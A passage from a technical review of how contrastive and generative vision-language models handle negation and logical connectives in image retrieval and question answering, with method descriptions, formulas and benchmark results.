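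The 34.5% is also lower than the 39% that another paper reports for unmodified CLIP. The figures may not be comparable, however, because that paper reports only 10.2% for NegCLIP, whereas *SpaceVLM* reports 26.8% and Kim and colleagues report 28.5%.

### Using CLIP's own response to "no"

If the text encoder represents negation but the score makes too little use of it, strengthening that signal should help. Sammani and colleagues try this with the probe they trained to detect negated captions. The probe's weights define a direction $w$ at each layer, scaled to length 1. When a query contains a negation, they change the end marker's internal values $h$ to

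$$h' = (1-\alpha)h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert w.$$

They do this at every layer, with $\alpha=0.13$. Larger values damage the rest of the caption's meaning.

The table gives the percentage of SimpleNeg queries for which the top-ranked image lacks the forbidden object and fits the rest of the query, as judged by models of three sizes.

| Model | Largest judge | Middle judge | Smallest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
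| CLIP | 44.9 | 46.0 | 46.9 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on negated captions | 53.1 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| CLIP with steering | 54.3 | 53.7 | 54.0 |

Steering improves CLIP by seven to nine points and performs about as well as fine-tuning on millions of negated captions. Sammani and colleagues write that steering outperforms all the alternatives, but for the top-ranked image it does so only with the largest judge. On N-COCO, recall@1 rises from 0.60 to 0.80, a difference of two queries.

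This is the most direct evidence that CLIP's own processing of "no" is useful, since no parser supplies the negated noun. It does not show how the noun affects the result. Steering adds the same direction for "no people" and "no dogs", and adding one fixed vector to the finished embeddings could not produce a different correct ranking for each. Steering may work because changes at earlier layers can interact with the noun in later ones, or it may simply favor emptier scenes. Comparing the steered rankings of the same photographs for "no people" and "no dogs" would help separate these explanations.

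Kang and colleagues keep information that CLIP normally discards. Their dense similarity maps contain the cosine similarity between every text token and every image patch, and a small network with two convolutional layers turns each map into a score. Because "no" has its own row in the map, the network can learn from training examples how the word should affect the score. A search system using this method would have to store many vectors per image and run the network for every image it compares with the query.

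Dense maps improve results on negation less than splitting the caption does. On the COCO questions, unmodified CLIP ViT-B/16 gets 41.4%. With the same model, *SpaceVLM* cites 48.6% for the dense maps and reports 68.1% for its own method. On VOC2007, the dense maps get 49.0% and SpaceVLM gets 78.5%. Keeping more detail is therefore not enough by itself, at least with a network this small.

### Combining separate scores by rule

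The methods described so far deal only with negation. *NSFL* (Vexler, Idan and colleagues, 2026) also covers "and" and "or". It adapts fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. In fuzzy logic, "and" usually takes the lower of two truth values, and "or" takes the higher.

Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be an image's matches with the two concepts, $S_{AB}$ its match with a phrase that joins them, and $S_M$ its match with the full query. The main rules are:

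$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A and B:}\quad & 2S_M-\max(S_A,S_B)\\
\text{A or B:}\quad & \max(S_A,S_B,S_{AB},S_M)\\
\text{A but not B:}\quad & S_A-g_B\,(S_{AB}-S_A)
\end{aligned}$$

The factor $g_B$ is the image's match with $B$ divided by the highest such match among the candidates. The rule for "not" measures how much mentioning $B$ raises the score, then subtracts that amount instead of adding it. (Each rule also has an exception. For "not", an image whose match with the joined phrase is lower than its match with either concept keeps the joined score.)

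In the beach example, the highest match with "people" is 0.25:

- Empty beach: $0.27-\frac{0.18}{0.25}(0.22-0.27)=0.306$
- Crowded beach: $0.26-\frac{0.24}{0.25}(0.29-0.26)=0.231$
- Crowded street: $0.16-\frac{0.25}{0.25}(0.22-0.16)=0.100$

The empty beach now leads by 0.075. Mentioning people had lowered the empty beach's match and raised the crowded beach's, and the rule reverses both effects. None of the three phrases in this calculation contains "no", although the method uses the full query to select its candidates.

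For "a beach and people", the rule gives the crowded beach 0.32, the street 0.19 and the empty beach 0.17. For "a beach or people", the scores are 0.29 for the crowded beach, 0.27 for the empty beach and 0.25 for the street, assuming the full query's own match is never the highest. This is the inclusive reading of "or", since the photograph with both comes first.

Vexler and colleagues tested the rules on BLIP and SigLIP, not CLIP, using 5,000 COCO images and 100 queries of each type. The table shows mean average precision over the top 100 results. "Vector arithmetic" means adding the two concepts' embeddings for "and", and removing the direction of $B$ from $A$ for "not".

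| Query | BLIP | BLIP with rules | BLIP with vector arithmetic | SigLIP | SigLIP with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.049 | 0.166 | 0.155 |
| A or B | 0.622 | 0.730 | not applicable | 0.735 | 0.754 |
| A but not B | 0.323 | 0.514 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 0.461 |

Queries with "not" improve the most on both models, as expected if ordinary scores already approximate "and" and inclusive "or" but give a denied concept the wrong sign. With BLIP, removing a direction works better for "not" than the fuzzy rule. For "and", adding the embeddings does much worse than encoding the full query, so the full query's embedding contains useful information that the sum lacks.

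Splitting a query into concepts doesn't guarantee an improvement. On a text search benchmark built from Wikipedia, taking the lower score for "and" and the higher for "or", with a corresponding rule for "not", gave a mean average precision of 0.056. Searching with the full query gave 0.065, and the rules of Vexler and colleagues gave 0.079. Similarity scores aren't probabilities on a common scale, so the same score may mean different things for different concepts.

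### Scope, double negation and captions without negation

The methods with the largest gains rely on something outside the contrastive model to identify the negated phrase.

| Method | How it identifies what the query denies | Other outside input |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction with anchor | rule-based parser | a few neutral words |
| SpaceVLM and its extension | language model | thresholds, plus penalty weights in the extension |
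| Know-Thy-Not | rule-based parser | penalty formula |
| CLIPGlasses | small network trained on CLIP's features | captions with known negated objects |
| Steering | no separate step | 4,000 negated captions and their originals |
| Dense similarity maps | small network trained on the maps | training images and captions |
| NSFL | the query comes as a logical formula | a rule for each type of formula |

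A parsing mistake can reverse the result. Aggarwal and colleagues report that their parser has trouble with phrases such as "a large, decorative, but clearly not present, table", and they suggest replacing it with a small language model.

Scope is a problem even in simpler sentences. Kim and colleagues describe a parser that takes the main noun of the negated phrase. For "a street with no red car", that noun is "car", so the method wrongly penalises a street with a blue car. A language model could return "red car" instead, but the score might still fall for a blue car or a red bus, because each matches part of the phrase. For "a car that is not red", subtracting "red" can penalise a blue car parked beside a red sign, because the score applies to the whole image.

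NSFL avoids scope errors at this stage because someone has already written the query as a formula. But its rules cover only a fixed set of formulas. For "A and B and C", applying the two-concept rule twice gives worse results than using a rule made for three concepts, so the method can't yet handle arbitrary nested queries.

Double negation is likely to cause more trouble. "A beach that is not without people" should return crowded beaches. A parser that looks for words such as "not" and "without" would probably mark "people" as negated and remove it. Steering would push the caption further towards negation, and CLIPGlasses could apply its penalty as usual. A language model could instead rewrite the query as "a beach with people" before CLIP processes it. The three main NegBench templates contain at most one negation each, so scores on them don't measure how well a method handles double negation.

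Performance on captions without negation is easier to preserve, because a method can leave their scores unchanged. SpaceVLM does this by design. CLIPGlasses uses a small classifier to switch off its penalty for these captions, and its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, falls only from 53.9% to 53.3%. CoN-CLIP, whose text encoder changed in training, gets 51.0%. Steering also needs a way to switch off, which its own probe could provide.

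The harder cases are captions whose wording doesn't match what should be absent from the image. "A no smoking sign" contains "no", but a suitable photograph may well show a cigarette, and subtracting "smoking" could lower its rank. "A deserted beach" means a beach without people but contains no negating word, so a parser that looks for "no" or "without" would miss it, and the caption would get CLIP's ordinary score.

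## Whether models built on a language model do better

Most methods for fixing negation in a frozen CLIP use a parser or a separate formula for the negated phrase, because the caption's vector represents it badly. In a generative vision-language model, a language model processes the image and the whole question together, without a caption vector, and answers in words.

### From image features to an answer

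Such a model usually has an image encoder, a language model and a small network that connects them. The encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image. The connecting network converts these vectors into the format of word vectors, and the language model receives them in the same sequence as the words of the question. With image vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ and words $w_1,\dots,w_k$, it computes

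$$p(w_{k+1}\mid v_1,\dots,v_n,w_1,\dots,w_k)$$

for every possible next word, picks one, and repeats. In each layer, the vector for "bicycle" can draw on both the word "no" and the patches that show a bicycle. In CLIP, text and image meet only in the final dot product.

Many of these models still take their image features from a contrastive encoder. LLaVA uses CLIP ViT-L/14, so if it handles "no" well, contrastive training can't have removed the necessary information from the image features. LLaVA is only a partial control, though, because it also replaces CLIP's text encoder with a much larger network. And LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patch vectors from a layer before CLIP's final embedding, so its success wouldn't show that one vector per image is enough.

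### NegBench with four captions, or one at a time

Alhamoud and colleagues gave LLaVA an image with all four captions from a NegBench question and asked it to choose one. LLaVA clearly beat the CLIP models on COCO, VOC2007 and the synthetic images. The researchers suggest that its language model, Vicuna, had learned from text with plenty of negation.

In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (May 2026), Gu, Leong and colleagues reported results for eleven open models. They also showed each model one caption at a time and asked whether it was correct. To pass this stricter test, a model has to accept the correct caption and reject the other three. The table shows a selection of the results, in per cent, with OpenAI's CLIP for comparison.

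| Model | COCO: four options | COCO: one at a time | VOC2007: four options | VOC2007: one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 39 | not tested | 38 | not tested |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 62.1 | 46.8 | 77.4 | 74.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 39.0 | 37.9 | 65.3 | 58.7 |
| Qwen-VL-7B-Chat | 24.3 | 36.9 | 23.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.0 | 42.1 | 87.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.5 | 45.5 | 84.1 | 70.4 |
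| InternVL 3.0 8B | 93.2 | 54.1 | 95.4 | 70.3 |

InternVL scores 93.2% on COCO, where the three question types are about equally common. Even if it gets every affirmation and hybrid question right, it must answer about 80% of the negation questions correctly to reach that score, compared with about 7% for CLIP.

Some of InternVL's lead may still come from seeing the options together, since the correct caption often contradicts the other three. The one-at-a-time test removes that clue, and accuracy on COCO falls to 54.1%. The drop is less severe than it looks, because the model must judge all four captions correctly to succeed. A model that judged each caption correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right in about 55% of cases, compared with 6% for random guessing.

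The pass mark is also slightly lenient. If $P$ is the model's probability of answering "yes" to the correct caption and $Q$ its highest probability of answering "yes" to a wrong one, the model passes when

$$\sqrt{P(1-Q)}>0.5.$$

With $P=0.9$ and $Q=0.7$, it passes even though it would probably accept a false caption.

The question format can also make a model look less able than it is. Qwen-VL-7B-Chat scores at chance with four options, but it passes 61.6% of the one-at-a-time tests on VOC2007, so negation can't be the only reason it does badly on the four-option questions.

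In either version, a model that accepts "there is no fork" for a picture with a fork may have ignored "no" or overlooked the fork. Also asking "Is there a fork?" would distinguish the two. Gu and colleagues found that less consistent models tended to accept several captions for the same image more often, so the one-at-a-time scores may also reflect a general tendency to say yes.

### NegVQA: the same question with "not"

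*NegVQA*, from May 2025, pairs each negated question with its original, such as "Who did not write this book?" with "Who wrote this book?" Each question has two options, the original correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, and the negation swaps which is right. Random guessing would get 50% of the questions right on average.

The test covered 20 models from seven families. Their accuracy fell by 29.7 points on average when the question contained a negation. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

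The pairing makes it possible to estimate how often a model takes "not" into account. Let $p$ be its accuracy on the original questions and $r$ the share of negated questions in which it uses the "not". If it answers the underlying question equally well either way, and the two kinds of error are independent, its accuracy on negated questions is

$$A=rp+(1-r)(1-p).$$

A model that always ignored "not" would score $1-p$, so a good model could fall far below chance. The table's right-hand column gives $r$, calculated from the published accuracies. All values are percentages.

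| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Estimated use of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-1B | 80.7 | 32.2 | 21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3 | 47.9 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3 | 40.3 | 30 |
| Cambrian-8B | 83.8 | 55.7 | 58 |
| Cambrian-13B | 83.6 | 50.3 | 50 |
| Cambrian-34B | 87.4 | 59.9 | 63 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2 | 72.7 | 77 |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5 | 74.5 | 83 |

These estimates are rough. A model that guessed on every negated question would also get 50% in the right-hand column. The independence assumption is doubtful too, because Qwen2-VL-72B gets 91.8% on negated questions about text in images but 64.1% on those that require reasoning. Its estimated use of "not" is 93% for the first kind and 71% for the second, so negation may be harder to apply when the question is harder.

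*NegVQA* also reports a hint of a U-shaped trend, in which accuracy on negated questions falls at first as models grow and then recovers. The proposed explanation is that a small model ignores "not", so getting better at the original question makes it worse at the negated one. This is consistent with the formula, in which increasing $p$ lowers $A$ whenever $r$ is below one half.

However, this explanation doesn't fit the clearest examples. From Cambrian-8B to Cambrian-13B, accuracy barely changes on the original questions but drops by 5.4 points on the negated ones. Between its two sizes, LLaVA-1.5 gains one point on the original questions and loses 7.6 on the negated ones. If $r$ had stayed at 45%, the loss would have been about 0.1 points. The larger models in these pairs seem to use "not" less often. The U-shape also isn't universal, as Qwen2-VL and Molmo improve from their smallest to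 their largest models without a dip.

NegVQA tests a narrow use of "not". A model can solve almost every question by answering its un-negated version and choosing the other option, without confirming that anything is absent from the image.

### Changing only the prompt

The models in the 2025 test are now old. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested newer ones in October 2026. Its method first reduces a question to a pattern, so that "Which animal is not standing?" becomes "Which X is not Y?" It then shows the model three solved questions with a similar pattern and asks for a one-sentence rule. It puts the pattern and the rule before the test question and reuses them for later questions of the same kind.

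The table shows accuracy in per cent with an ordinary prompt and with this method. DNVQA is the paper's new set of 1,000 questions that express negation through words such as "missing" or "other than".

| Model | NegVQA: ordinary | NegVQA: with rule | DNVQA: ordinary | DNVQA: with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 61.2 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 51.0 | 54.4 | 46.7 | 56.9 |
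| InternVL3-8B | 65.1 | 79.1 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6 | 75.5 | 50.5 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision2-8B | 73.2 | 76.3 | 60.6 | 66.6 |

With an ordinary prompt, the 8B models now score about as well as Qwen2-VL-72B did in 2025, or a few points lower. The method improves every model without changing the image or the model's weights. This suggests that the image features already contain enough to answer the questions it corrects, and that at least those errors come from how the model handles the question.

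Better logic may not explain all of the gain. The solved examples show how the benchmark works, and one generated rule is to choose the option with "the incorrect attribute or action". Even a randomly chosen pattern and rule raise InternVL3-8B from 65.1% to 76.1%, which is most of its rise to 79.1%. But a random pair adds only 0.4 points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Cai and colleagues gave models a rule that should solve the test: remove the negation, answer the positive question, then choose the other option. With this rule, Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 29.8%, as would be expected if it often answered the positive question but didn't switch to the other option.

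### Counting only questions the model can answer

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, from October 2026, more directly separates errors in understanding the question from errors in recognizing what is in the image. It first asks a question such as "What is the color of the clean shirt?" and keeps only the cases the model answers correctly. It then asks "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" in a separate query and measures how often the answer changes. If the model answers "blue" both times, a failure to recognize the color is an unlikely explanation.

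The table gives the percentage of answers that changed on two sets of image questions, GQA and PTR. The right-hand column is the average over four sets of questions without images.

| Model | GQA images | PTR images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.3 | 31.8 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 72.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.2 | 66.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.4 | 57.1 | 42.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.7 | 68.6 | 54.8 |

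Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer in 26% to 31% of the image cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 39% to 43%. Stronger models were already available by then, so these figures don't show the best the technology can do. When either model changed its answer, it nearly always stayed in the right category, for example by naming another colour.

The models fail at least as often without images. The text questions are of different kinds, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but an image encoder can't cause errors on questions without images. So a generative model's problem with "not" can come from its language model.

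One objection to this test is that people rarely ask what is not the color of a shirt. A model might treat "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it, which the test counts as a failure. NegBench's sentence about a person and no fork is much more natural, so the high scores on NegBench are compatible with the repeated answers on this test.

The internal cause partly resembles CLIP's problem, in that "not" has an effect in the right direction but the effect is too weak. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" promotes favoured alternatives and reduces the model's attention to the words from which it retrieves the original answer. In one attention head, attention to those words falls from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeds, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeats the original answer. The model is also more likely to repeat its original answer when it is more confident in it.

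Training can strengthen the effect. After training on negated questions without images, Gemma 3 12B changed 96.6% of its answers on held-out questions of that kind, up from 58.1%. Across five other question sets combined, including the two with images, the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%.

### Tests that mix reading with seeing

Some apparent failures with "not" probably have another cause. In *What "Not" to Detect*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked models to draw a box around whatever fits a description, such as a dog that is not black. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B had an average precision of 37.8 on the negation part of the OVDEval benchmark, well below the 54.0 of Grounding DINO, a smaller specialised detector.

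A stricter version of the score penalises a model for drawing the same box for "black dog" and "dog that is not black". This lowers Grounding DINO's score by 17.2 points but Qwen's by only 1.9, so Qwen's low score seems to come mainly from difficulty in placing boxes. On another benchmark, the smaller Qwen-2.5-VL-3B scores 18.5 on descriptions of what is present and 19.2 on descriptions of what is absent, which also suggests that negation is not the main problem.

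*Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to describe the safety features missing from a scene, such as the guard on an angle grinder, and reports that current models struggle. But the task gives a model no negated sentence to interpret, and a model could fail because it doesn't recognise the grinder or know that it needs a guard.

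*FINER* (2026) finds that even leading multimodal models make errors on precise negative queries, and that queries with many details remain hard after extra training. Much of that difficulty could again come from checking the details.

### "And" and "or"

The evidence for generative models is almost entirely about "not". NegBench's hybrid captions join a true statement and a denial, but Gu and colleagues don't report results for them separately. LogicBench would be a natural test of "and" and "or", although its unclear use of "or" would remain a problem.

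*OrLog* (January 2026) has the best recent comparison of all three connectives, but it uses no images. Its language models often treat "or" as "and", so adding a separate logic program helps most on simple "or" queries. For "A but not B" queries, the program raises top-result precision by only 0.02 to 0.03, barely more than for "and" queries.

An additive scorer would show the opposite pattern, giving a high score to an item that matched either part of an "or" query but getting "but not" queries wrong. The language models' mistakes with "or" therefore look like a misreading of the condition. It is still unknown whether the same happens with photographs. One could test this by showing a model a photograph of a dog alone and asking whether it shows "a dog or a bicycle, or both", along with separate questions about each object.

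### What differs besides the score

LLaVA's advantage over CLIP shows that a contrastively trained image encoder can provide the information a model needs to answer many questions containing "no". It doesn't show why LLaVA does better, because almost everything else about the two models differs. The language model in LLaVA-1.5-13B has about 13 billion parameters, while the two encoders of CLIP ViT-L/14 together have fewer than half a billion. LLaVA's language model was also trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then on examples of questions and answers.

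According to *NegVQA*, only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not". That is close to the 0.70% of LAION-400M captions that contain a negation word, though conversations are longer and the counts cover different words. If negation is rare in both sets of image-related data, much of LLaVA's advantage probably comes from what its language model learned from text alone.

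Training details can also matter more than the architecture. LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-1.6-13B share the same basic design, but on COCO with four options the older model scores 62.1% and the newer one 39.0%, the same as CLIP. Familiar images may also help the strongest models. Gu and colleagues attribute the high NegBench scores partly to training on vast public data, since COCO and VOC2007 are old and widely used collections.

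A cleaner comparison would use one frozen CLIP image encoder, one language model and one set of training captions. In one version, the language model would turn each caption into a single vector for comparison with the image embedding. In another, it would process the caption together with the same image embedding and output a score. If the two versions did equally well on "no", CLIP's weaker text encoder would be the more likely cause. If only the joint version succeeded, the problem would be combining text and image so late. Adding the patch vectors to the joint version would show how much a single image vector leaves out.
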